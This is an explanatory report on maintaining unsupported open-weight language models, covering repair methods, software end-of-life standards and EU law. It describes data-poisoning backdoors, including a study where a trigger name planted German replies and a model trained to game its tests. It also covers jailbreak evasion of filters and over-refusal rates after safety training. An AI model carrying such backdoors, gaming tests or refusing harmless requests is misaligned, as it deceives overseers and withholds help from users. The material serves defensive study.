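|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 83.1% | 18.3% | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.8% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
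| Aya 23 8B | 88.3% | 90.3% | 1.7% | 49.4% | 44.0% |

Aya had the largest drop in toxicity and lost the most general knowledge. Its score on computer security questions fell from 66 to 52 per cent, so a deployer should check scores on the subjects its users ask about as well as the average score.

Another set of patches was designed to make three models refuse harmful requests. Three kinds of jailbreak worked every time on the unpatched models and never on the patched ones. But one of the attacks had only five tries per request, and zero successes in 100 cases is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. Arif and colleagues also measured fluency, but a model can be fluent and still refuse harmless requests, so a deployer should test for such refusals before trusting the patch.

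Patches interfere with one another, which is the biggest problem for a model that will need several repairs. In a separate test, a toxicity patch alone reduced Llama 2's toxic rate from 100 to 43 per cent. When the team trained the same prefix further to reduce gender bias, the rate rose to 58 per cent, even though half of the new training data repeated the toxicity examples. A third round of training, on harmful requests, raised it to 85 per cent. Averaging two separate patches left the rate at 100 per cent. The deployer should therefore keep the examples from every repair and rerun all the earlier tests after each new one.

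### Activation steering

Steering changes the model's activations while it is answering. To make a model refuse more often, the deployer runs a set of harmful and harmless prompts through it, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction *v*, which the software adds at a chosen layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength. A positive value pushes the model towards refusing and a negative value towards complying. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used 256 pairs of prompts to find this direction. The basic method needs no training, and the deployer can switch it off by setting α to zero.

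Despite this convenience, steering hasn't produced better results than a written instruction. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompts and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. Any steering method that had a stronger effect than a written prompt also caused more side effects. One steering method raised the score for the intended behaviour by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but made the model worse on other measures. The side effects tended to grow with α and were worse when users wrote in languages the training hadn't covered. Most of these tests concerned the topic or style of an answer, so they are only indirect evidence about safety repairs.

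Some side effects of steering can make the model less safe. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering consistently changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, because the steering directions partly overlapped with the refusal direction. A deployer that steers its chatbot towards a friendlier tone could therefore make it easier to jailbreak. Checking for overlap in advance isn't enough to predict these side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which covers 67 behaviours on three models, the similarity between two directions explained at most 23 per cent of their effect on each other.

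Steering also corrected none of the factual errors in the models for which *Detection Without Correction* reports results. It is probably most useful for a quick experiment, or for a narrow change of style after a written prompt has failed. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem found that fine-tuning can change the refusal direction, so the deployer has to recalculate *v* after any further training.

### Low-rank adapters

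An adapter can make larger changes because it works inside the model's layers. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices. Low-rank adaptation, usually called LoRA, freezes a matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16,777,216 values. At rank 16, *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, so together they have 131,072 values, or 0.8 per cent of the number in *W*. The deployer trains *B* and *A* on examples of the fault with corrected answers, mixed with ordinary requests that the model should keep answering as before.

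Arif and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter on the same toxicity data as their prefix. The adapter reduced toxicity by 73 per cent and the prefix by 69 per cent. The adapter had 40 million values across the whole model and made the model 24 per cent slower, compared with 2.5 per cent for the prefix. A deployer can avoid the slowdown by adding *BA* to *W* once and saving the result as a new model. Keeping the original file allows the deployer to undo the repair.

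Training a model to refuse more can make it refuse far too much. Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models, which had no safety training, in three ways: on example answers, on examples that explained why each request was safe or harmful, and on pairs of better and worse answers. They trained all the weights instead of an adapter, but the choice of examples matters in both cases. The table gives the results for two of the models.

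| Model | Training | Attacks that succeeded, StrongREJECT | Attacks that succeeded, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| | Example answers | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| | Examples with reasons | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| | Pairs of answers | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| | Example answers | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
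| | Examples with reasons | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| | Pairs of answers | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |

The harmless requests sounded alarming, so these refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see. Training on examples with reasons greatly improved Gemma's result on one test with almost no increase in wrongful refusals, but more than a third of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked. The same training made Llama refuse 43 per cent of the harmless requests, so a method that suits one model may not suit another.

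### Editing and unlearning

Model editing tries to change a single fact without training on many examples. In ROME, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues published in 2022, the software first finds a layer that helps the model recall the fact. It records the activations *k* that represent the subject, and works out the output *v* that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes the layer's matrix:

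*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*z*ᵀ, with *z* chosen so that *z*ᵀ*k* = 1

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* now gives exactly *v*. The method also chooses *z* to disturb other inputs as little as possible. This works best for a simple fact, such as the name of an organisation's director. A new eviction law changes the answers to hundreds of differently worded questions. Supplying the current law in the prompt is safer than editing the weights, because editing one fact often leaves related answers unchanged and many edits in a row can damage the model's other abilities.

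Unlearning aims to remove knowledge or a skill. A common method trains the model to predict one set of texts badly while still predicting another set well, by minimising

loss on texts to keep − λ × loss on texts to forget

where λ controls how hard the training pushes the model to forget. If λ is too high, the model also gets worse at related subjects. If it is too low, the knowledge stays. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, and that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Members of the public can't fine-tune a model on the deployer's server, but the deployer's own later training could bring the knowledge back.

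Retraining without the unwanted material is a better option if that material came from the deployer's own fine-tuning. Suppose the association trained an adapter on old letters and later found a tenant's medical details among them. It can delete the adapter and train a new one without those letters. The base model was never trained on them, so this removes their contents completely.

### Damage from ordinary fine-tuning

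Even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence of this going back to a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues. One likely reason is that refusal depends on a small part of the model, which training for another purpose can easily disturb. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem cite research that traced refusal to about 50 attention heads in Llama models.

Training a model on safe examples helps, but it can also hide remaining misbehaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes research on models that had learned to misbehave from narrow training data. Mixing in harmless data, or fine-tuning again on good answers, stopped the misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but it returned when a prompt resembled the original training data. After any fine-tuning, a deployer should therefore run its safety tests both in ordinary wording and in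 the format of the training examples.

### Clean data and hidden backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a name. Scanning the model's files for malicious code won't find a backdoor, because it is part of the weights. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data was in the training set.

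Their own experiments show that adding clean data can even make poisoned data work. They told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A model trained on the mixture answered in German to 72 per cent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

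The explanation seems to be that in the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists have the task without the German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple model, in which the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

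*n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task or to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives an *L* of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 0.76.

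The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. In the poisoned examples, a model was instructed to game its tests and did so. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7 per cent of unrelated questions when given the same instruction. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate was 15.7 per cent under that instruction but stayed near normal under an ordinary one. The size of the effect depended on how closely the clean data resembled the poisoned data. Clean examples of general instructions produced a smaller increase in this experiment and had no effect in the German one.

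Clarke and colleagues started with ordinary models and mixed the poisoned and clean data in one training run. A deployer repairing an old model would add clean data after any poisoning, so these results don't show that clean fine-tuning activates a backdoor in a model of unknown origin. The findings matter more to a deployer that inherits a dataset and mixes it with its own. Testing a model trained on the inherited data alone could miss a backdoor that the mixture creates, so the deployer has to test the final model. The deployer could also remove features that mark where each example came from, such as a standard heading, which Clarke and colleagues suggest but haven't tested.

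### What backdoor tests can show

Finding a trigger and reproducing the behaviour proves that a model has a backdoor, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Llama 3 models use about 128,000 different tokens, which allow about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible triggers of three tokens. Trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take more than 60,000 years. Some methods narrow the search by working backwards from a suspicious output, but they require the tester to guess what the backdoor does.

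In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with gamed tests, an instruction that only resembled the trigger still brought out part of the misbehaviour. It is therefore worth running the same questions with different names, dates, languages and system instructions to see whether any variation changes the answers sharply. A test that used every name except Michael would have missed the German backdoor.

If a stranger fine-tuned the model, the surest remedy is to start again from the developer's original weights, check their hash, and repeat the fine-tuning with known data. This removes anything the stranger added, but not a backdoor in the original weights. If the original weights aren't available, the deployer has to rely on limiting the model's access to tools and data.

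### When a patch is better than a filter

A filter is better than a patch for rare but serious faults, such as revealing a tenant's debts, and for attacks that change often. The deployer can update a filter without affecting the model's other answers, but each new version of a patch needs a full round of tests because it may affect any answer.

A patch is better when the fault is common and the user still needs an answer. Suppose the association's chatbot sends 10,000 replies a month and 400 of them are rude. A filter that catches 80 per cent of rude replies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of polite ones would block 416 replies and let 80 rude ones through. If a patch first reduced the rude replies to 100, and those were no harder to detect, the same filter would block 179 replies and let 20 rude ones through.

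The association should try a written instruction first, since it costs almost nothing and did better than steering in Yang and colleagues' tests. It mostly failed against toxic text in Arif and colleagues' tests, however. If it fails here, a learned prefix is the next cheapest option, followed by an adapter. In this example, the patch keeps 237 replies a month from being blocked. If it also makes the chatbot refuse 300 harmless questions, the association is better off with the filter alone.

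## What software end-of-life practice offers

Organisations have run unsupported software for decades, and governments have written rules for it. The rules were meant for operating systems, routers and hospital equipment, but a deployer whose AI model is no longer supported by its vendor faces many of the same questions, starting with how long it may keep the model and who is responsible for the model during that time.

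### Rules for unsupported products

NIST, the US standards institute, sets out the usual rule in control SA-22 of its security catalogue for federal agencies (reproduced in CSF Tools' *SA-22*). The control applies to systems at every security level. When a developer stops supporting a component, the organisation has to replace it or arrange other support, from its own staff or an outside company. NIST allows exceptions for components that do an essential job no newer technology can do, and for systems so isolated that a replacement can't be installed. It suggests keeping unsupported components off public networks.

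Some organisations also let system owners keep an unsupported component. Tarleton State University's *SA-22*, for example, allows this if the owner documents why the university needs the component and someone approves the decision. Small deployers are likely to need this option because they often have neither a replacement ready nor anyone to support the old model.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is stricter about firewalls, routers and other devices at the edge of a network. In February 2026 it ordered civilian federal agencies to remove unsupported edge devices, and its *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) encourages everyone else to do the same. Agencies had three months to list the affected devices, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. They have a year to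 remove devices whose support had already ended, and 18 months to remove the rest. The order also covers services that contractors host for an agency, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate*, so an agency can't avoid it by renting the equipment.

Canada's advice is closer to what an ordinary company could follow. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Obsolete products* recommends an inventory listing each product's name, version, location, support status and business owner. The organisation should start planning a replacement when the vendor announces the end of sales, well before support ends. If a product has to stay in use after that, the organisation can isolate it, switch off functions it doesn't need and monitor it more closely, but it should document these measures, review them regularly and set a date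 for full replacement.

The Canadian centre also warns that AI tools now find software flaws faster, so a product can become unsafe before its official end-of-life date. For anyone deploying an old model, this is mainly a reason to keep the runtime up to date.

British guidance puts more weight on knowing what a product does. *Decommissioning assets*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends recording each asset's purpose and the data it handles, and looking for "shadow IT", which is equipment or software that staff use without the IT department's knowledge. A model that an employee downloaded two years ago for a trial, and that a team still relies on, would count. The NCSC also helps enforce Cyber Essentials, the UK's basic security certificate. ITPro's *The NCSC just urged enterprises to ditch Windows 10* notes that the certificate requires supported software.

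Hospitals find these rules especially hard to follow, because a scanner can outlast its operating system by many years. NHS England's *Data Security Standard 8 unsupported systems* (2023) involves the organisation's senior information risk owner in decisions about such equipment and refers to "the myth of a standalone PC or network". Staff may call a machine isolated even though people still move files to it on USB sticks or connect it for repairs.

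### When an AI model counts as unsupported

CISA defines an edge device as unsupported once its manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects or updates it. Most open-weight models would count as unsupported from the day of their release, because developers rarely update the weights afterwards. If the housing association applied SA-22 literally to its chatbot's weights, it would have to replace them with another model that is also unsupported.

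The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, or IMDRF (2023), has a more useful definition, which calls a device "legacy" if nobody can reasonably protect it against current threats, regardless of its age. A ten-year-old infusion pump may be safe enough on a well-designed network, but a newer pump may not be if it has a flaw that nobody can fix or block.

IMDRF also divides a device's life into stages, with a period of limited support between full support and none. In that period, the manufacturer no longer sells the device but may still fix some flaws, and it should tell hospitals what it will no longer do. Once support ends, most of the responsibility passes to the hospital, which may need compensating controls and staff training. Llama 3.1 is in something like the limited-support stage, because Meta still accepts fault reports but hasn't said what it will do about them.

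It makes sense to apply the two definitions to different parts of an AI model. The runtime is ordinary software, so the association can use CISA's definition and replace any version that no longer gets fixes. It should use IMDRF's definition for the weights and ask whether its tests, filters and access limits still protect tenants well enough.

### The four OpenEoX dates

Rules about unsupported products are hard to follow when vendors don't publish clear dates. OpenEoX is an attempt to put those dates into a standard format that software can read. OASIS Open's *OASIS Members Publish White Paper to Advance Global Framework* (2025) announced the plan, with support from Cisco, Dell, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Red Hat. Harband and Roguski (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in Product Lifecycle Management*, define its four dates:

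- general availability, when the vendor first releases the product
- end of sales, the last day a customer can buy it from the vendor
- end of security support, when the vendor stops issuing security patches
- end of life, when the vendor stops all support

A vendor may keep answering customers' questions for a year after its last security patch, so a company that checks only the end-of-life date could run a vulnerable product for that year while believing it was supported.

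Vendors now have a legal reason to publish such dates, because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires information about support for many products. But OpenEoX was unfinished in spring 2026. In *Motion for #176* (Hagen, 2026), a committee member proposed submitting a release candidate of the core format for publication. The core contains only the dates. The shell, a separate part that connects them to a particular product, was still a draft that April.

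### The lighter CLE format

Ecma International's *Common Lifecycle Enumeration (CLE) specification* (2025) became a standard in December 2025. CLE suits a volunteer who maintains one package and doesn't want to write a full support policy. Harband and Roguski, who each work on one of the two formats, describe them as complementary.

A CLE record is a list of events, each with a number, a type, the date it takes effect and the date the maintainer published it. Ecma International's *Event types* includes the end of development, support, distribution and life, as well as a change of name and replacement by another version. A maintainer can't edit a published event but can add a new one that withdraws it, so a customer can see that the maintainer once announced an end date and later changed it.

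The Apache Software Foundation already publishes a record in this format. In July 2026 it added several events to record that it had stopped distributing old versions of a product. Some had taken effect the previous December, so a deployer that relied on the record alone would have learned about them seven months late. The delay is at least visible, because the record gives both the date an event took effect and the date it was added.

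### Whether the formats cover AI models

Neither format officially covers AI models. CLE defines a component as a unit of software or hardware. OASIS Open describes OpenEoX's scope in the same terms, and the draft shell has product types only for software, hardware and hardware that contains software. But SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Propose Standard For End-of-Life Security Disclosures* reports that, according to the OpenEoX white paper, its fields could also apply to AI models.

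A deployer could describe a model in either format today. CLE identifies components by package URL, a standard type of name for software packages. Package URLs have a form for models on Hugging Face that includes the repository and the exact commit. CLE also allows several names for one component, as long as they refer to the same bits. A copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in another account could therefore share the original's record if the hashes match, but a compressed version would need its own.

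Two features of these formats fit open-weight models badly. Ecma International reserves the end-of-distribution event for makers that control distribution, but no developer controls the copies of an open-weight model. Both formats also depend on someone announcing that support has ended, and many models lose their maintainers without any announcement.

Software practice offers two partial solutions to the second difficulty. The *cdx:lifecycle Namespace Taxonomy* in CycloneDX, a format for listing a product's components, includes the date a manufacturer went out of business. That date could be recorded for Coqui, the start-up behind XTTS-v2. An outsider can also publish end-of-life dates, as VulnCheck's *End of Life* does for products from Hewlett-Packard and others. Someone could run a similar service for popular open-weight models, but would have to label dates as estimates when the developer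 hasn't announced any.

### A sample record

If its chatbot ran on Llama 3.1 70B, the housing association could keep the following record. The facts about the model are real, but the association's entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | Where the field comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Product and vendor | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Meta | OpenEoX |
| Identifier | Hugging Face repository name and exact commit | OpenEoX and CLE |
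| File hashes | One SHA-256 hash per file | OpenEoX |
| General availability | 23 July 2024 | OpenEoX |
| End of sales | Never sold. Missing from Meta's download process by August 2026 | OpenEoX |
| End of security support | "tba" (to be announced) | OpenEoX |
| End of life | "tba" | OpenEoX |
| Superseded by | Llama 3.3 70B | CLE |
| Treated as unsupported from | 1 September 2026 | Added |
| End of training data | December 2023 | Added |
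| Version in use | 4-bit compression, prompt version 14, runtime fixed by hash | Added |
| Fine-tuning | One adapter, trained on 2,000 repair requests | Added |
| Last safety test | 12 October 2026, 2 failures in 300 cases. Next due 12 January 2027 | Added |
| Matching filter | Guard model's version, hash and threshold, tested with the model on the same date | Added |
| Permitted tools | Look up the sender's tenancy record, draft a reply | Added |
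| Known faults | Describes eviction law as it was before the Renters' Rights Act | Added |
| Owner and expiry | Head of tenant services. Permission ends 31 March 2027 | Added |

carabiner-dev's *OpenEoX Parser, Go Types and Protobuf definitions* (2026), a software library for reading these records, stores "tba" as 31 December 9999. It includes a function to check whether a date is actually unknown, but a program that skipped this check and sorted products by end date would put the orphaned model last, as if Meta had promised it the longest support. The association therefore sets its own date from which it treats the model as unsupported.

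Ordinary software rarely needs the other added fields, because two offices that install the same version of a word processor get much the same program. The same model weights can behave differently with another prompt or level of compression. The filter belongs in the record because the October test measured the model and the filter together. If the association installs a newer filter or changes its threshold, that result no longer applies to the service, even if the model's files haven't changed.

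A software maker normally gives customers a list of known faults and the version that fixes each one. No fixed version of this model is coming, so its list should instead give the safeguard that deals with each fault. Here, that safeguard is the rule that sends every eviction question to staff.

CycloneDX may be the most convenient place to keep this information. It has had a component type for machine-learning models since 2023, and it lets users add their own fields. A spreadsheet would also work for a deployer with three models, if someone keeps it up to date.

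### How users respond when support ends

Miller and colleagues (2025) studied widely used packages on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code, and found that abandonment was common and that many projects that depended on an abandoned package never responded. Projects removed abandoned packages significantly faster when the maintainer had clearly stated that support was over. This doesn't prove that the statement caused the difference, since maintainers who announce the end of support may also suggest a replacement. Still, the finding is a good reason for the association to write down its own end-of-support date instead of waiting for Meta's.

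Other users pay for security updates after regular support ends. Microsoft stopped supporting Windows XP in April 2014, when many British hospitals and government offices still depended on it. The UK government paid about £5.5 million for another year of updates across the public sector. It let the deal end in April 2015 and that month published *Obsolete platforms security guidance* (2015) for organisations that still hadn't moved off XP. The guidance offered short-term measures but made clear that they wouldn't remove the risk.

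Two years later, the WannaCry attack disrupted a large part of the health service. The National Audit Office reported that most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and that the hospitals had not installed the available patch. Paying for support would not have helped them. Windows XP did need another fix, but Microsoft released it for free during the attack.

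Extended support usually becomes more expensive each year, which encourages customers to move off the old product. For Windows 10, Microsoft charges businesses $61 per computer for the first extra year, and the price doubles in each of the next two, so all three years cost $427. A deployer can create similar pressure by requiring a more senior person to approve each renewal of an exception.

No company seems to sell extended support for AI models that their vendors have stopped maintaining. Microsoft could keep fixing Windows XP because it still had the source code and engineers who knew it, and one patch worked for every customer. An outside company trying to repair Llama 3.1 would lack Meta's training data, and each customer's fine-tuning would complicate any repair.

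A deployer can buy support for the software around the model. Red Hat publishes a support schedule for its AI Inference product, which runs models, but it expects customers to upgrade promptly and aims its fixes at the latest version. Before signing up, the deployer should check that the latest version still runs the old model. Hosts also have policies for ending support for the models they serve. Under DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy*, the company may change its notice periods for commercial models to match the developer's schedule. Customers can learn from the policy how long DigitalOcean will keep a model running, but it doesn't commit anyone to repairing the weights.

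### Virtual patching

When a company can't fix a flaw in a web application, it can use a web application firewall to block requests that exploit the flaw. Security engineers call this virtual patching. It is the closest equivalent in ordinary software to putting a filter around a model, and people have used it for much longer.

A firewall can protect old software very well when its rule is narrow. Suppose an old payments page has a flaw in the box for account numbers. If the firewall accepts only eight digits in that box, an attacker can't get any command through it, including commands nobody has thought of yet. If the flaw is in a page nobody uses, the firewall can block the whole page.

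Rules that try to recognise attacks are weaker. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a logging library that many Java applications use. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a short text containing a certain command. Firewall companies quickly released rules that looked for the command. Within days, attackers were splitting it into pieces that the firewalls didn't detect and that Log4j put back together. The rules gave companies time to install the real fix, but companies still needed to install it.

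In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for this kind of mismatch. They left the malicious part of each request alone and changed the formatting around it until the firewall and the application interpreted the request differently. They found 1,207 ways past five well-known firewalls, including those from Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare. This count is a poor measure of what share of real attacks the firewalls stop, since most attackers use standard tools and many of the 1,207 are probably variations on a few weaknesses. It does show that a determined attacker has many possible bypasses to look for.

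A filter around a language model has the same problem, but worse. In the tests described earlier, for example, Llama Guard 3 missed most harmful prompts in Base64, which many models can read. An engineer can make a firewall reject any web request that breaks the published grammar for requests. That approach doesn't work for a language model's filter, because English has no such grammar and a tenant who writes an ungrammatical message should still get an answer.

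The lesson from web firewalls is to define what the system accepts wherever possible, instead of listing what it rejects. The account-number rule is like the chatbot's four fixed labels, and blocking an unused page is like removing a tool. For open-ended conversation, a deployer has to settle for a filter more like the Log4Shell rules. Companies expected to replace those rules with a proper fix, but the deployer of an orphaned model may depend on the filter for years.

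### Reporting faults when there is no vendor

Software flaws stay on record after the vendor stops fixing them. The CVE programme gives each publicly known flaw an identifier and can label the record to show that the product was already unsupported when the identifier was assigned. In April 2024, two flaws in old D-Link storage devices got this label. D-Link issued no patch and told owners to retire the devices, and CISA added the flaws to its list of those attackers are known to be exploiting. Owners who checked the list could learn that they needed to act even though no update was coming.

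This works for flaws in a model's loading code or runtime, such as those in Keras and Ollama, but it is less clear how it would work for the weights. A CVE record describes a particular flaw in particular versions, and engineers can usually agree on whether a version has it. A jailbreak may work in 30 per cent of attempts on one model, 5 per cent on its compressed version and not at all after a small change to the prompt. Giving each rewording its own identifier would soon produce thousands of records that no deployer could use.

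A researcher who finds a fault in an orphaned model still has several places to report it:

| Fault | Who could receive the report | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the runtime or loading library | The maintainers of that software | Fix it and warn users |
| Malicious or replaced model files | Hugging Face or another host | Remove the files |
| New jailbreak | Makers of filters, or the CERT Coordination Center | Update the filters, or publish a warning |
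| Harm that has already happened | The AI Incident Database | Add it to a public record |
| Fault in one organisation's service | The deployer | Change the safeguards or switch the service off |

The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers who can't reach a vendor or need to reach many at once. It normally gives vendors 45 days to write a fix, then publishes the report whether or not there is one. In April 2025 it published a note on Inception, a jailbreak technique that got past the safeguards of chatbots from several companies.

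That waiting period has no obvious use for an orphaned model. No vendor is preparing a patch, and nobody has a list of the organisations that run the model, so nobody can warn them privately. Keeping the jailbreak secret also leaves deployers exposed to anyone who finds it independently. A sensible compromise would be to send it to the main filter makers first and publish it once they have had time to update their filters. Longpre and colleagues (2025) propose a shared centre that would pass reports of AI flaws to everyone affected. It would help most if deployers of old models could register with it.

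Until such a centre exists, each deployer has to receive reports about its own service. The association could publish a security address on its website and name the person who reads it. It should also promise not to take legal action against people who test the chatbot in good faith, because some researchers won't report problems otherwise.

### Where the comparison with software fails

A software fix usually changes a small part of a program. An engineer can read the change, run the attack again and confirm that it no longer works. A language model's faults are not normally confined to a small part of the model. Its tendency to follow instructions hidden in a letter comes from billions of weights that also let it read the letter. Training can reduce the tendency, but nobody can read the changed weights and confirm that it is gone. The evidence has to come from tests, which cover only a sample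 of what people might write.

Software fixes also fail. Log4j needed several releases before its developers had dealt with Log4Shell and the related flaws. But when the first fix proved incomplete, engineers could find the remaining path in the code and close it. Someone who patches a model and finds that one jailbreak still works can't tell from the weights how many others do, although researchers have traced some behaviour, including part of a model's tendency to refuse, to a small number of its components.

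Replacing a model also differs from replacing conventional software because a new model is supposed to give different answers, whereas a database's makers treat any difference in answers between versions as a bug. If the association's old model fails 9 of 300 test cases and a newer one fails 6, the newer model looks better. But its 6 failures could all be cases that the old model handled correctly, and one of them could be the case about revealing a neighbour's debts. "Replace it as soon as support ends" is therefore a weaker rule for a model than for a router, where the new device does the same job with fewer known flaws.

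Customers can look up the known flaws in a software product and check whether their version is affected. They can therefore say that a server is fully patched, even though no software company knows every flaw in its products. No such list exists for a model's behaviour, and a model has no equivalent of being fully patched. Unpublished jailbreaks may still work after a deployer has dealt with every published one.

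An old model is easier to keep safe than old software in one respect. Once the deployer has converted the weights to a safe format, they contain no code for an attacker to exploit, and the model can act on other systems only through the software around it. An unsupported router lacks this separation because its faulty code also controls the network traffic.

### Which practices carry over

The practices that carry over best are those that don't require anyone to know what the fault is.

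| Software practice | How well it works for a model | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Very well | Add the prompt, compression, safety tests and matching filter |
| Named owner | Very well | The owner should run the service the model is used for |
| Isolation and limited access | Very well | Apply the limits to tools and data as well as networks |
| Exceptions that expire | Well | Renew only after a new round of tests |
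| Published end dates | Well for runtimes and hosted models, poorly for weights | The deployer sets its own date |
| Virtual patching | Well for fixed formats, less well for open text | Keep updating the filter |
| Outside support | Well for runtimes and filters | Don't expect repairs to the weights |
| Replacement by default | Only in part | Test the new model on the same cases first |

Expiring exceptions need the most adjustment. The main question when renewing a software exception is whether the replacement is ready, but a model's owner also has to consider whether the old model has become less safe since the last decision, so an expiry date alone isn't enough. On 31 March, the head of tenant services should have the January test results, a list of incidents, the runtime's support status and the scores of at least one possible successor. If nobody ran the January test, the permission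 should lapse and the chatbot should lose access to tenancy records until someone does.

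## Who is responsible in law when the vendor is gone

When a vendor closes or stops supporting a model, the deployer keeps its legal duties but loses the company that could have supplied the documents, fixes and advice needed to meet them. The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, its Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for digital products, and its new Product Liability Directive determines who compensates people injured by defective products. None of these would normally apply to the housing association's chatbot, which serves tenants in England.

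| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive: covers products that reach the market or enter service after this date |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: the remaining duties, including support periods |
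| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as lifts |

The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment, postponed the two AI Act dates. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when technical standards became available, but the legislators chose fixed dates, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

### Deployers' duties under the AI Act

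Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems. The provider is whoever develops such a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system has to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign trained staff with the authority to oversee the system
- use relevant and representative input data, as far as it controls them
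- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell workers before using the system on them, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if it appears to pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights

The Act partly allows for a missing provider. A deployer that discovers a serious incident normally has to tell the provider first. If it can't reach the provider, it has to report the incident as the provider would have had to, which usually means notifying the national regulator within 15 days.

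Providers must also keep their technical documentation for ten years, and each EU country has to arrange for regulators to retain access if a provider goes bankrupt. Deployers have no matching right to read the documentation. The EU's medical-device rules contain a similar arrangement and also require manufacturers to give six months' warning, where possible, before they stop supplying a device whose absence could seriously harm patients. Neither law requires anyone to take over maintenance.

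Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that was in service before the high-risk rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An orphaned system that nobody modifies can therefore remain exempt, and an owner who improves it may make it subject to the rules.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

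The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways a deployer can take on a provider's duties. The deployer can put its own name on a high-risk system, though a contract may allocate the duties differently. It can also substantially modify a high-risk system, or give an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, such as using a general chatbot to choose between job applicants.

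A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A runtime update that leaves the answers unchanged probably doesn't qualify, but an adapter that changes how a system ranks people might. The deployer of an abandoned high-risk system may therefore become its provider by repairing a serious fault, yet may have to stop using the system if the fault isn't repaired. CERRE reported that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

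The new provider has to manage risks, document the system, test its accuracy, carry out a conformity assessment and monitor the system in use. The original provider has to help by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing, unless it clearly specified in advance that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. If the original provider no longer exists, the new provider can't get this help.

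Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components. Open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. Read literally, this rule requires a company that builds a hiring tool on an abandoned language model to have an agreement with the model's supplier, even though no supplier is left to sign it.

### The computing threshold

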